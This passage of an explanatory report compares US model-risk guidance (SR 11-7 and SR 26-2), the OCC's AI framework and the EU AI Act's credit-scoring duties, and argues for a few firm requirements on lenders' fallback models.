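Raman and colleagues explain why model updates are hard to time. A drift alarm doesn't show whether a change is noise, temporary or permanent. Updating too quickly can discard relationships that still hold, but waiting too long keeps obsolete ones in the model. Timing is easier when the change comes from a statute, because the text specifies when the rule takes effect and whether it expires.

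### What US supervisors ask

On 17 April 2026 the main US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods, so it probably would not cover a bank's handwritten fallback rules.

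Under SR 26-2, monitoring means evaluating whether a model still performs as expected after changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions. If it doesn't, the bank may need to apply an overlay, adjust the model or replace it. The supervisors also advise banks to reassess a model's known limitations over time and to have procedures for responding to problems. Much of this carries over from the 2011 guidance, but SR 26-2 omits several of the earlier document's specific instructions.

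| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year for every model | Timing depends on the model, its use and the data |
| Changes to watch | Products, exposures, activities, clients, market conditions | The same, plus data relevance |
| Slow outcomes | "Early warning" measures soon after a model's introduction | No specific measures |
| Overrides | Track the reasons and the results | Not mentioned |
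| Limits on a model's use | A general tool for managing risk | An option when a bank must use a model before validating it |
| Replacing a model | Test old and new versions side by side | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping |

Neither list of changes includes new laws. "Data relevance" comes closest, because the collection law makes old loans a poor guide to new ones. But a bank could read both documents and check its clients and markets every month without assigning anyone to read proposed laws.

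The legal force of the guidance has changed too. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow SR 26-2 will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess these systems. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework creates no new requirements, but its considerations include procedures for suspending a system and reversing harmful actions.

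According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the main principle is that controls should grow with the harm a system could do. In the OCC's example, a simple agent with permission to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, a language model that drafts entries for the lender's map needs only light controls, but one that could cancel the switch to the fallback would need much stronger ones.

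### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is legally binding, classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A lender that builds and uses its own predictor has the duties of both a provider, which develops a system, and a deployer, which uses it.

- On robustness, the provider must design the system to perform consistently throughout its life and to withstand errors and faults as far as possible. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means.
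- On human oversight, the provider must make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- On monitoring, the provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. The deployer must watch how it operates and make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

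If a deployer has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the Act requires the deployer to suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A forecast that only costs the lender money wouldn't trigger this duty, so the lender can't rely on the Act for a loss limit.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. A trigger set when the Act passed would have gone off 16 months early, so the person who keeps the lender's map has to confirm each date shortly before it arrives.

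### Lighter guidance or firmer rules

Davis Polk, a law firm that advises financial institutions, reports a widespread view that the 2011 guidance was too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Examiners had long treated it as law. The guidance allowed simpler methods at banks with few models, so part of this complaint is about how examiners applied it.

A yearly review can be a burden and still come too late. If a bank reviews its predictor every December and a law takes effect in January, the next review is 11 months away. Prescriptive rules do the most damage when they lock in the model itself. For example, the published equations in the official stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stayed the same while mortgage lending changed.

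One argument for firmer rules is that a bank with no fallback saves money every year until a law changes, and borrowers or the deposit insurer may then bear some of the loss. Another is that flexible guidance depends on examiners who can recognise a weak plan. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* reports that staff cuts have reduced the number of experienced examiners, and that the OCC and the FDIC proposed a higher threshold for formal findings against banks. Supervisory pressure can change practice quickly, as it did when the ECB pushed banks to make provisions for climate risks, though nobody has shown that this improved their forecasts.

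The stronger case is for a few firm requirements that let lenders choose their own models. Supervisors could require a named person, an up-to-date map of rules, a review before any relevant law takes effect and a tested fallback. The invented lender's fallback costs $240,000 a year, about 1.3% of its annual profit, and an examiner can check that it exists without judging the lender's statistics. A small lender with one predictor could fit the map on a single page. No one knows whether such requirements would reduce losses, and SR 26-2 is too recent to compare banks' losses under the old and new approaches.
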